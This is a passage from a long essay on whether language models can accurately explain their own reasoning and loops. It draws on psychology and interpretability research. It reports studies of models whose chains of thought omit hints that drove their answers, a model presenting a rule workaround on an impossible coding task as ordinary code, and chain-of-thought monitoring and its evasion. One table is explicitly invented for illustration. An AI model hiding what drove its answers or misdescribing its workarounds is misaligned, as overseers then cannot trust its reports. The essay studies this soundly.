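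In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people may have little ability to report accurately on their own mental processes. In one experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer suggested that position had influenced their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

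*Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, uses the shoppers as an example. They didn't know why they had chosen as they did but gave an answer anyway, without meaning to deceive.

The main objection is that position may not have caused the choice. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that shoppers may have examined the stockings one at a time from left to right. If a shopper kept the latest pair unless it seemed worse than the one before, they would always end up with the last pair, on the right, because the pairs were identical. That shopper would be correct to deny that position mattered. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested something similar. But a shopper who said that the chosen pair was better made would still be wrong, since all the pairs were the same.

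The experiment also can't show how often people are wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations where they expected mistakes. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied more ordinary choices. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, and then reported how much weight they had given to each of nine attributes. The researchers used the choices to estimate the weights participants had actually used. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Many people had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were nearly as high when these people were excluded.

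Participants might have inferred their weights from their own choices, as an observer could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed all of a participant's choices to another person and paid that person for accuracy. The observers were less accurate than the participants, which suggests that the participants had some access to how they chose. The same comparison is useful for models, because an explanation that an outsider can produce from the same text is not evidence of introspective access.

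### Hints that explanations leave out

Researchers can test a model by adding a known influence to its prompt and checking whether its explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 this way in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they began each prompt with worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. Across the tests, accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

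In one question, the model had to judge whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was a plausible sentence about sport. Without the bias, it explained that such shots are part of football and answered correctly. With the bias, it wrote that the phrase probably belonged to American football or golf, and chose (A), "implausible". This explanation was wrong, though it looked like a real reason for the answer. The researchers checked 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

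Those models had no special training in reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested models with such training in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was probably the cause. Some answers change by chance, and the researchers corrected for this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

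Another of their experiments resembles the triangle problem. They trained models with reinforcement learning in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and the scoring rewarded that answer. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. So training can teach a model to give a wrong answer without teaching it to write down why.

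More recent models still leave out such influences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company changed something about a task, for example by adding a hint, and a second model tried to tell whether the change had affected the answer. In one set of health questions, the change shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a seemingly independent rationale. However, Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the change more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's reply can therefore sometimes be more informative than the reasoning before it.

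*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises an objection to the stocking experiment that could apply here too. It argues that critics of introspection confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, when only the process is a proper target. On this view, a model might fail to mention a hint but still describe its steps correctly. The fairer test compares the process a model describes with the one it used.

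### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues made this comparison in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes "36+59=". The model does the sum within the layers that produce its answer, without writing any working. Two paths run side by side:

| Path | What it combines | Result |
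|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | A total near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | A total ending in 5 |

Neither path's result is enough alone, but together they give 95, which is correct. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, at 3 away, and the next closest is 85, at 7 away.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described using the method children learn at school: adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is partly right, because both the school method and the model's actual method use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But the researchers found no carrying step, and the model uses the rough estimate in its place.

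Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums separately from learning to do them. It learned to explain them from explanations that people wrote, and to do them by being trained to predict the right token. Its explanation of a sum therefore doesn't have to match how it worked out the answer.

The same mechanism could produce the error in the receipt example. For 47 + 38, the last-digit path gives 5, and the rough path should give about 85. If the rough path gave 78 instead, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 75. A person who got 75 would almost certainly have forgotten to carry. A model asked about its mistake might well give the same convincing explanation, even though it had never tried to carry anything.

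One traced sum in one small model can't show how often this happens. Attribution graphs also rely on a simplified copy of the model and can miss parts of the computation. But the objection about causes doesn't apply to this example, because the model misdescribed the process itself.

### Training a model to explain itself

If models learn to explain themselves from human explanations, training on accurate ones might help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B. They used interpretability tools to obtain descriptions of its features, then trained several models to produce such descriptions. The first score below measures how closely a description matched the known one. The second measures how well a description of a whole set of activations predicted where similar activations occurred:

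| Model explaining Llama 3.1 8B | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76 | 50 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 74 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40 | 43 |

The trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B explained the original better than a much larger model did, especially on whole activations. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own internals. But Llama 3 8B, a different model, did just as well, so the advantage may come from having similar activations, which a different model can also have. The researchers also acknowledge that this isn't strictly self-explanation, because the original stayed fixed while its copy was trained.

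They also trained models to predict how an answer would change without part of the input, such as a hint. Most of the explanations in the hint studies lacked this information. A model trained this way on its own loops might give better reasons for them, but the researchers didn't test that.

### Reasoning that a task requires

The most common defence of written reasoning is that hint studies test tasks a model can do without it. A model can copy a hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. For a longer problem, a model may have to write down intermediate results because it can't do all the work before the next token. The text is then part of the computation, and leaving out a step would make the answer wrong.

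Emmons, Jenner and colleagues make this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). In their tests, models that needed to reason in writing could hide what they were doing only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people. OpenAI's results for Astra are consistent with this. Its monitors generally did better when the chain of thought was longer, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text.

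This is a good reason to trust long derivations more than short justifications, but as models improve, they may no longer need to write down reasoning that earlier models had to. OpenAI found that Astra could do far more without a chain of thought than earlier models could. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

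In a spiral, the defence also covers only part of the text. When the model with the receipt writes that 47 and 38 come to 75, that number leads to the total of 101. But the model also writes "Maybe I should go more slowly", and the sum doesn't depend on that remark. The restart might have come from a learned habit of rechecking or from a tendency to copy earlier text. When Wang and colleagues banned words such as "wait", models still checked their work, so they can check without the usual announcement.

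A chain of thought can therefore be a good record of what a model repeated and a poor record of why.

### What models write when they are stuck

In a few cases, it is possible to set a model's explanation of a spiral beside what researchers found or suspect:

| Case | What the model wrote | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, triangle problem | It wrote 48 "by accident", a demon had possessed it, its fingers were possessed | Training had rewarded 48, and the model had probably memorised it |
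| Claude Opus 4.6, integral | The integral is so symmetric that every approach leads back to itself | Not traced |
| Gemma 4 31B, title of a television episode | "I am looping" | Researchers suspect that it didn't know the title precisely |
| Gemini, self-criticism | An infinite looping bug | Google used the same phrase but gave no detailed cause |

The remark about possessed fingers is not literal, but it places the error correctly. The model multiplied correctly but wrote the wrong number as its answer. Anyone reading the transcript could see that, so identifying the error doesn't require introspection.

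The remark about an accident is less accurate, because an accident suggests a random slip and the model consistently tended to write 48. The printed passages contain no suggestion that the model might have seen the problem before. Its explanations are ones people give for typing errors, so it seems to have described its mistake the way a person would describe a similar-looking one.

It would have been hard for the model to do better, because the wrong label was stored with the training problem and never appeared in text the model could read. The label affected the model only by changing its weights during training. The model might still have guessed that it had memorised 48, since it kept producing that number after correct working. But a careful reader could make the same guess, so even the right explanation wouldn't have proved that the model had access to the cause.

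The remark about the integral is easier to check, because it concerns the mathematics. To arrive at I = I, the model seems to have combined two equations, in which J is a second unknown:

I = π²/3 − 4J and J = π²/12 − I/4

Multiplying the second equation by 4 gives 4J = π²/3 − I, which rearranges to the first, so combining them could only produce I = I. The immediate problem was that the model treated one equation as two, though symmetry may explain why it kept finding that equation.

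The most accurate statement in the table is "I am looping", but writing it didn't end the loop. It also describes only what the model was doing. A model can recognize a loop from its own text, but that text usually doesn't contain the reason for the loop.

### The interviews with Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic interviewed three instances, or separate runs, of the model. According to one, when the model thrashes, something "external to its reasoning" overrides its own computation. It also described knowing what is right and feeling pulled by a force one can't control.

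This description fits what Anthropic found fairly well. The model had worked out 24, and something other than that calculation led it to write 48. But "external" is true only in the narrow sense that the stored answer came from outside the written reasoning. It was stored in the same weights that did the algebra.

The statement may fit so well because the instance had already seen a description of thrashing. The system card attributes thrashing to a conflict between the model's internalised answer and its correct reasoning, and the interviewed instance likewise described a conflict between what a model computes and what it is compelled to do. One instance had no added context, while the others had read a draft of the card, Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, or both. Anthropic doesn't identify which instance made the statement, or say whether the drafts already contained the card's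 explanation of thrashing. Even the instance without added context presumably needed some description of thrashing before it could comment, because Anthropic had only recently coined the term.

The statement can't be a direct report of the episode, because the thrashing happened in a training run whose activations weren't available to a model answering questions later. The interviewed instance shared much of what the earlier one had learned, but it had no record of that failure. Its wording is consistent with this, since it referred to "the model's own computation", argued from the structure of the situation, and put an "if" before any claim about its own experience.

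A 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, suggests how to test such statements. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they worked out that they could tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third credited his hint, even after persistent questions. Some people had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said it had helped and denied that the real hint had.

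Anthropic could do something similar with drafts of the card. It could give one instance a draft with the true account of thrashing, a second a draft with a false account attributing it to poor arithmetic, and a third only the transcript. If each of the first two repeated the explanation it was given, their statements would be summaries of the drafts. Anthropic reports no such test, though it calls interviews an imperfect method, as did the model.

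A correct answer from the third instance would still be hard to interpret. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, a paper about training people to introspect, points out that accurate reports can come from inference or from general theories about how minds work. Claude Opus 4.6 has presumably read a lot about reinforcement learning and memorisation, so it could work out a likely cause without introspecting. The interview is therefore best treated as informed commentary. Stronger evidence would require researchers to control the internal state that a model has to report, as they do when they inject a concept into its activations.

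### When the reasoning leaves less text

All of these comparisons require written reasoning to examine. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to tell what it is doing from its chain of thought. Most of the drop came from shorter chains of thought that omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needed, and Astra's were more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, the gap was much smaller for the longer ones.

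The reasoning Astra does write may also be less reliable as evidence. OpenAI tested how well models could follow instructions about their chains of thought, such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra could also write at length as if it were working on a different question. OpenAI's most worrying results come from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra usually disguises its reasoning. However, its chains of thought were also less informative in ordinary tests.

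When Astra got round the rules of an impossible coding task, it often described its workaround as an ordinary way of organising code. GPT-5.6 Sol was more open about bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but someone reading Astra's account could easily miss that it had failed the task.

If a model can do more of its reasoning without text, it could also get stuck without text. OpenAI doesn't report this in Astra. Ordinary models pass through a fixed number of layers before producing each token, so a model that alternated between 24 and 48 inside those layers couldn't do so for long. Models that reuse the same layers many times could do so for longer. The small puzzle-solving models that Lai and colleagues studied work this way, and they sometimes stayed near almost-correct answers without producing any text.

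Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as using a looped design of this kind. The experts it quotes worried mainly that other companies would copy the design and take it further, not that Astra's own reasoning was necessarily harder to monitor. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought.

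An agent that got stuck without writing its reasoning would still leave a record of its actions. A monitor could have counted Mythos Preview's 847 attempts to use the broken tool from that record alone. But without the model's comments between attempts, it would have been harder to tell whether the model was repeating itself or testing a new idea each time.

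## Do models have any access to their own internal states?

Someone reading a spiral has only the text, but the model writing it can also use attention to draw on the activations from earlier tokens, which hold much more than the words. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 48 and then a complaint about it, the activations that led to the 48 were still available. The complaint might have depended on those activations or only on the words.

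To tell these apart, researchers change something inside a model and check whether the model's account of itself changes too. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this with nine of Anthropic's Claude models.

### What counts as introspection

Lindsey sets four criteria for a model's report about its internal state:

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
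|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report is true | A model claims knowledge that it lacks |
| Grounding | The state causes the report, so a different state would change it | A model correctly calls itself a language model, but only because training taught it the phrase |
| Internality | The state affects the report directly, not through the model's own text | A model rereads its last few sentences and concludes that it is obsessed with a topic |
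| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state before reporting it | An urge to say "love" completes the sentence "I am thinking about love" |

Metacognitive representation is the hardest of these to test. Suppose researchers push a model's activations towards "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to answer, then write "love" because of the push. The report is accurate and depends on the activations, but the model registered nothing before writing the word. Asking the model whether it notices any unexpected thought is a better test, because a push towards "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes". Even this gives only indirect evidence, as Lindsey acknowledges.

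### Injecting a concept

Concept injection is a form of steering in which the model has to report what happened. To inject "dust", for example, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust" and recorded its activations just before the reply. Lindsey then subtracted the average activations for other words, much as with the emotion vectors, to get a direction for dust.

A new prompt then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations. It asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, the software added a multiple of the vector to one layer's activations, from just before the question to the end of the reply. On control trials, it added nothing.

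A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The report had to come first because a model that has already written the word can infer from its own text that something is wrong. In one failed trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" while describing its normal state, and then changed its answer. In the seahorse replies, too, the model rejects the fish only after writing it.

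With injections at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 succeeded on about 20% of trials. The other models did worse. No production model raised a false alarm in 100 control trials, so the successes are unlikely to be lucky guesses. Base models raised many false alarms and showed no net ability to detect injections. All these models are older than Claude Opus 4.6, the model that thrashed, so the results don't show what it could do.

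Lindsey tested whether injections simply make a model more likely to say yes by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. It didn't say yes more often. An injection might also make the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as dust, with claiming to detect a thought being the easiest way to do so. In another test, the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was still 18%.

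The failures are as relevant to spirals as the successes, because an internal state can shape what a model writes even when the model denies detecting it. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model replied that it detected no injected thought, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Detection also depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies hinted at the right concept. A model that keeps retrying failed reasoning usually hasn't been told what to look for.

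### Intended or accidental?

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to thrashing, because the model has to account for a word it seems to have written by mistake. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and filled in the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident, correctly.

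Lindsey then repeated the conversation but injected the "bread" vector while the model was processing the sentence, before the forced answer. The visible text stayed the same, but the model was more likely to accept "bread" as intentional, and it invented a reason why the word had come to mind. Injecting an unrelated word had less effect, and injecting "bread" after the answer didn't have a similar effect.

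Only the model's earlier activations had changed, so its judgement depended partly on them. The judgement was still wrong, because the model had not chosen the word, which shows that a report can draw on an internal state and mislead.

Injecting slightly more than halfway through the model's layers produced the strongest effect. Injecting about two-thirds of the way through, which worked best in the detection test, did not work here. Lindsey thinks the simplest explanation for the results is a set of separate, narrow mechanisms rather than a general ability to inspect internal states.

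Models also have some control over these states. Lindsey told models to write out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". The word was more active when models were told to think about it, but it often stayed above its normal level when they were told not to. Similarly, 48 might stay partly active in a model that is trying to stop writing it.

### Detecting an injection, or only something odd

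In the detection test, something is unusual on every trial with altered activations, so a model could succeed by detecting that something is odd without registering that anyone had changed its activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) compares this to a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a layer get too large. The rule could reliably detect altered activations without representing them as its own internal state.

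They added a third kind of trial, in which they left the model's activations unchanged but included a long passage in the prompt telling it to be obsessed with a concept. They used five open models because they couldn't run the test on Claude, whose internals are not public. When Gemma 3 27B could choose only between an injection and nothing, it never reported an injection in ordinary control trials. But it reported one in 48.5% of trials with the obsessive prompt, and in only 10.9% of trials with a real injection.

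They also let models choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and nothing. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B with one wording of the question:

| What the researchers did | Model reported nothing | Model reported an injection | Model reported a manipulated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the obsessive prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

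The model reported some kind of manipulation in 78% of the trials with an injection and 45% of those with the obsessive prompt. When it did, it called the manipulation an injection 52% of the time in the injection trials and 38% in the obsessive-prompt trials. So it could tell the two apart only weakly, if at all. Its replies to injections also varied a lot by concept.

This is a good objection to treating detection as proof of self-monitoring, but the comparison with Claude is imperfect. In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 70B detected injections best when they were made at layer 2 of 80, whereas Claude did best with injections much later in the model. A change as early as layer 2 may be hard to distinguish from a change to the prompt.

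A vague sense of oddness also can't explain how Claude named the right concept. However, Lindsey isn't surprised by the naming once the model has detected something, because models steered toward a concept tend to talk about it anyway. Lindsey also suggests a detector for unusual activations as one possible mechanism. The disagreement between the two papers is therefore less about what the models may be doing than about whether it counts as introspection.

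In a spiral, even a vague alarm might give a model a reason to stop, although it wouldn't identify what had gone wrong.

### Does a model know itself better than an observer does?

A model has privileged access if it can identify something about itself more accurately than an outsider with the same data could. In the study by Morris and colleagues, people had this kind of advantage over observers.

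Binder and colleagues reported such an advantage in 2024. They fine-tuned a model to predict how it would respond in hypothetical situations, and fine-tuned other models to predict that model's responses. The first model predicted its own responses better than the others did.

Song and colleagues (2025) offered a simpler explanation. According to Lindsey's account of their work, models predict each other better the more similar they are. A model is most similar to itself, and they found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this similarity would produce. This would also explain why, in the study by Li and colleagues, a close relative of Llama 3.1 8B described that model's features as well as a copy of the model did.

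In another paper, Song and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, under which a model's report must be more reliable than anything an outsider could produce with the same computing or less. Singh and colleagues show that some apparent successes don't meet this standard.

One of these, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, concerned conflicts between what a model had learned and what a prompt claimed. For example, the model has learned that Paris is the capital of France, but the prompt claims that it is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly each answer appeared in the activations and sorted the scores into three bands. After seeing some examples, the model had to predict the band for each answer. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and had no access to the model's processing of the prompt:

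| Share of bands predicted correctly | The model | The classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, learned answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, claimed answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, learned answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, claimed answer | 42% | 50% |

The classifier learned from far more examples than the model saw, so the comparison isn't fair. Its results still show that the task can be done without looking inside the model, but not that the models did it that way.

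In a similar test, Ji-An and colleagues gave models sentences about right and wrong, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and had them predict scores derived from their own activations. When Singh and colleagues replaced these with scores unrelated to the sentences' moral meaning, accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always choosing the more common answer. The models had probably been judging the sentences rather than their own activations.

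Singh and colleagues consider a 2025 study by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices, such as between flats or fridges, for 100 imaginary people. Each person had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes. The training data included 5,000 example choices but not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the models how much weight they gave each attribute.

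The weights the models reported correlated with the weights they actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Versions without the fine-tuning couldn't guess the weights, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for new kinds of choice. The models couldn't have inferred the weights from their own answers, because those answers were in other conversations.

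However, fine-tuning might have stored a fact such as "I care about price" alongside the habit of choosing cheap flats. The model could then report the fact without any access to the decision as it happened. Even this would be useful for thrashing, since training stored a preference for 48 that a model might in principle be able to report too. But a model has much less opportunity to learn about itself from one mislabelled problem than from thousands of choices.

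### Training a model to report on itself

Training can make models' reports much more accurate. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its multiple-choice answers would change without a hint, it was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training. The untrained model had almost always predicted that the hint made no difference, although it did in about half the cases. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, was exactly right 58.1% of the time.

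This training uses explanations of how the model behaved at the start, but fine-tuning can change the behaviour. A model might then learn to describe an earlier version of itself. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B to minimise

loss = error in the explanations + λ × change in behaviour

where λ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Even with this second term, the behaviour changed somewhat. Suppose the original model answers A with a hint and B without it, so the training explanation is that removing the hint changes the answer to B. After training, the model answers B either way, and the old explanation is no longer true.

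The trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour about 88% of the time and its original behaviour 78.5% of the time, even though it was trained only on explanations of its original behaviour. Where the two differed, it described its current behaviour in 79% of cases. The figure was 82% for moral judgements of stories from Reddit and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. Guo and colleagues call this effect introspective coupling.

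The coupling disappeared when they set λ to zero and let the behaviour change freely. When they varied how often the training explanations agreed with the model's current behaviour, coupling required agreement in about 70% of cases. But this threshold doesn't explain some of their results, so they don't claim to know exactly when coupling occurs.

The current behaviour might simply have been easier to describe. To check, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model on the new model's behaviour and explanations. The copy described the new model's behaviour correctly only 78.5% of the time, so the new model was better at describing its own behaviour than the copy was.

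They also tested whether the answer and the explanation share a cause inside the model, by copying activations from one question into another and measuring how both changed. When this shifted the answer in one direction, it usually shifted the explanation the same way, with a correlation of 0.89. In the model trained with λ at zero, the correlation was 0.53. This is good evidence of grounding, because the explanation depends largely on the same activations as the behaviour.

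A model could still do all this by working out what it would answer without the hint and reporting the result. Singh and colleagues raise this objection to Binder and colleagues, and it applies here too. Simulating its own answer gives the model information that an outsider lacks, but doesn't require it to represent its own states as states. Predicting an answer is also different from reporting why it gave an earlier one.

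Researchers on both sides acknowledge limits to their work. Guo and colleagues don't claim that models are aware of their own thinking, and they trained each model on only one kind of task. Li and colleagues warn that important explanations still need checking against more rigorous methods. Singh and colleagues don't claim that models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach models to distinguish injections from manipulated prompts. They admit that they have no direct test for the strong kind of introspection they have in mind, and that passing their three-way test wouldn't prove it.

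These results suggest that some of the reports models make depend on their activations, and that training can produce more such reports. But there is no good evidence yet that a model can examine its own processing and find out why it is stuck.

### "I keep writing 48 by accident"

Any reader of the triangle transcript could have made Claude Opus 4.6's remark. The remark therefore doesn't demonstrate introspection under Lindsey's internality criterion, even if the model's access to its own activations contributed to it.

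The "bread" experiment gives a reason to doubt that Opus 4.6 used its internal states to explain its answer. In that experiment, the model was more likely to accept a word as intended if the word was already active before the answer. In the triangle problem, the "say 48" feature was active from the start, so if Opus 4.6 had judged its answer in the same way, it should have been more likely to accept 48 as intended. Instead it called 48 an accident, which fits better with an inference from the written working. This is only weak evidence, since 24 was presumably active as well, and "by accident" is a common phrase after a mistake.

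A better test would keep the text fixed and change the cause. Researchers could give the model its own transcript and ask where the 48 came from, with several possible answers in random order: a slip in the arithmetic, an answer it already associated with the problem, or text that someone else had inserted. They would then repeat the question with the "say 48" feature suppressed, and again with an unrelated feature suppressed by the same amount. These invented results show how often two models might choose the associated answer:

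| Run, with the same transcript | Model whose report follows the cause | Model whose report follows the text |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60% | 60% |
| Unrelated feature suppressed | 58% | 59% |
| "Say 48" feature suppressed | 25% | 61% |

The two models are equally accurate unless the feature is suppressed. With it suppressed, the model would probably not have written 48 itself, so the best answer would be that someone had inserted it.

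The researchers would also give the transcript to a different model that had never seen the problem. If this model also chose the associated answer 60% of the time, the text alone would be enough to explain that figure. To apply Singh and colleagues' objection, the researchers would add a run in which the prompt mentions that some people remember the answer as 48. A model that could identify the cause should attribute the 48 to the prompt in that run and to its own association in the original run.

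Lindsey's "bread" experiment comes closest to this test, because it changes the earlier activations while keeping the words fixed, and the model's report changes. But it uses single words that the model never chose and doesn't involve failed reasoning. The experiments by Singh and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues don't involve spirals either, and Anthropic's published analysis of the triangle problem doesn't include such a test.

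The same design would work for the receipt. In one run, researchers would steer the model's activations so that it kept starting again. In another, they would leave its activations alone and paste the same restarts into its text. If the model gave the same reason both times, its explanation would not depend on what caused the restarts. The model might do better after training like that of Guo and colleagues, in which it would learn to predict whether removing its earlier attempts from the input would change its next one.

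## How far does the comparison with human rumination hold?

A model that keeps redoing the same sum looks a lot like a person who can't stop going over a mistake, and researchers have called both behaviors rumination. In psychology, the word means repetitive, hard-to-stop thinking about a problem, a failure or one's own distress. Psychologists disagree about what starts it and what makes it harmful, so how well the word fits models depends partly on which account one uses.

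### Low mood or a blocked goal

The best-known account of rumination is psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema's response styles theory, from 1987. In this theory, rumination is a habitual response to low mood in which people keep passively focusing on how bad they feel and why. *Constructive and Unconstructive Repetitive Thought* (Watkins, 2008) describes the cycle that is supposed to follow. Low mood brings sad memories and gloomy expectations to mind, and these lower the mood further. Rumination strengthens both effects and also makes the problem behind the mood harder to solve.

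In experiments with adults, rumination does harm mainly in people who already feel low. For others, ruminating when told to does no more harm than distraction. *Rethinking Rumination* (2008), a review of the theory, found good support for the claims that rumination worsens depression and impairs problem solving. But rumination seems to predict the start of a depression more consistently than how long it lasts.

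Martin and Tesser, two other psychologists, explain rumination as a reaction to a blocked goal. When progress falls short of what a person expects, thoughts about the goal keep returning until the person reaches it or gives it up. In one study that Watkins describes, new college students thought more about people and activities from home when college had cut them off from these. Such thoughts can be useful if they lead to a solution or a decision to drop the goal, but they do harm when a person can neither make progress nor let go. Someone who stops applying for jobs but still wants one hasn't given up the goal, so on this account the thoughts keep returning.

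This account fits models better because it doesn't require a low mood. The model with the receipt has a task, gets a result that doesn't match, and tries again. Claude Mythos Preview wrote that it was giving up on the unprovable inequality, then kept working on it, much like a person who stops trying but still has the goal. But in the model, the goal may persist only because the problem statement stays in its input.

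Taken literally, Martin and Tesser's definition also excludes most spirals. They define rumination as conscious thoughts that recur when nothing in the surroundings requires them. A model in a spiral is still working on a task from a user or a training program, and it computes nothing between requests.

### Brooding and reflection

Psychologists usually measure rumination with a questionnaire that asks how often people do each of 22 things when they feel sad. In *Rumination Reconsidered*, Treynor, Gonzalez and Nolen-Hoeksema (2003) noticed that 12 of the 22, such as thinking about how sad you feel, overlap with the symptoms of depression. They removed those items because a link between the answers and depression could be circular.

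The other ten fell into two groups of five. One group, which they called brooding, includes thoughts such as "Why do I always react this way?" The other, reflection, includes writing down one's thoughts and analysing them. They then used interviews with 1,130 adults in California, a year apart, to estimate how well each group predicted later depression. With all scores in standard deviations, the result was

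later depression ≈ 0.51 × earlier depression + 0.16 × brooding − 0.06 × reflection

If two people start out equally depressed and equally reflective, but one broods one standard deviation more, that person's expected depression score a year later is 0.16 standard deviations higher. This is a small difference.

The apparent benefit of reflection is smaller still, and it depends on the other terms in the formula. Taken alone, reflection correlated with slightly more depression, both at the time (0.12) and a year later (0.08). Whitmer and Gotlib (2011), in *Brooding and Reflection Reconsidered*, also point out that the split between the two groups of items came from a random community sample, so it wasn't clear that it would also appear in people who were currently depressed.

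Gemini's statements that it was a disgrace resemble brooding more than reflection. Most other spirals resemble neither, because the questionnaire items for both concern a person's own moods, reactions and misfortunes. The restarts in the receipt trace, for example, concern only a sum.

### Asking "why" and asking "how"

Watkins argues that the style of repetitive thinking matters as well as its subject. Abstract thinking deals with causes, meanings and implications, while concrete thinking deals with the details of a situation and how to act in it. A student who fails an exam might ask, abstractly, "Why do I always fail?" or, concretely, "Which question took too long?" In experiments, depressed patients who focused on their negative feelings concretely were better at solving social problems afterwards than those who focused on them abstractly. Watkins suggests that concrete thinking helps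 partly because it supplies details about what to do next.

Leigh, Taylor and colleagues tested this on 95 pupils aged 11 to 16 at a London school (*Why is rumination unhelpful in adolescents?*, 2025). About half had many symptoms of depression and the rest had few. The researchers randomly assigned each pupil to practise either abstract or concrete thinking for eight minutes about upsetting events, some imagined and some real. The abstract group used questions such as "why did this happen to me?", and the concrete group used questions such as "what did I notice?"

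Each pupil then got the beginning and end of four stories, such as one about resolving an issue with friends, and had to describe how to get from one to the other. These were the average totals:

| Measure | Concrete thinking | Abstract thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Steps suggested | 19.06 | 15.16 |
| Effectiveness (sum of four ratings on a 7-point scale) | 18.72 | 15.62 |

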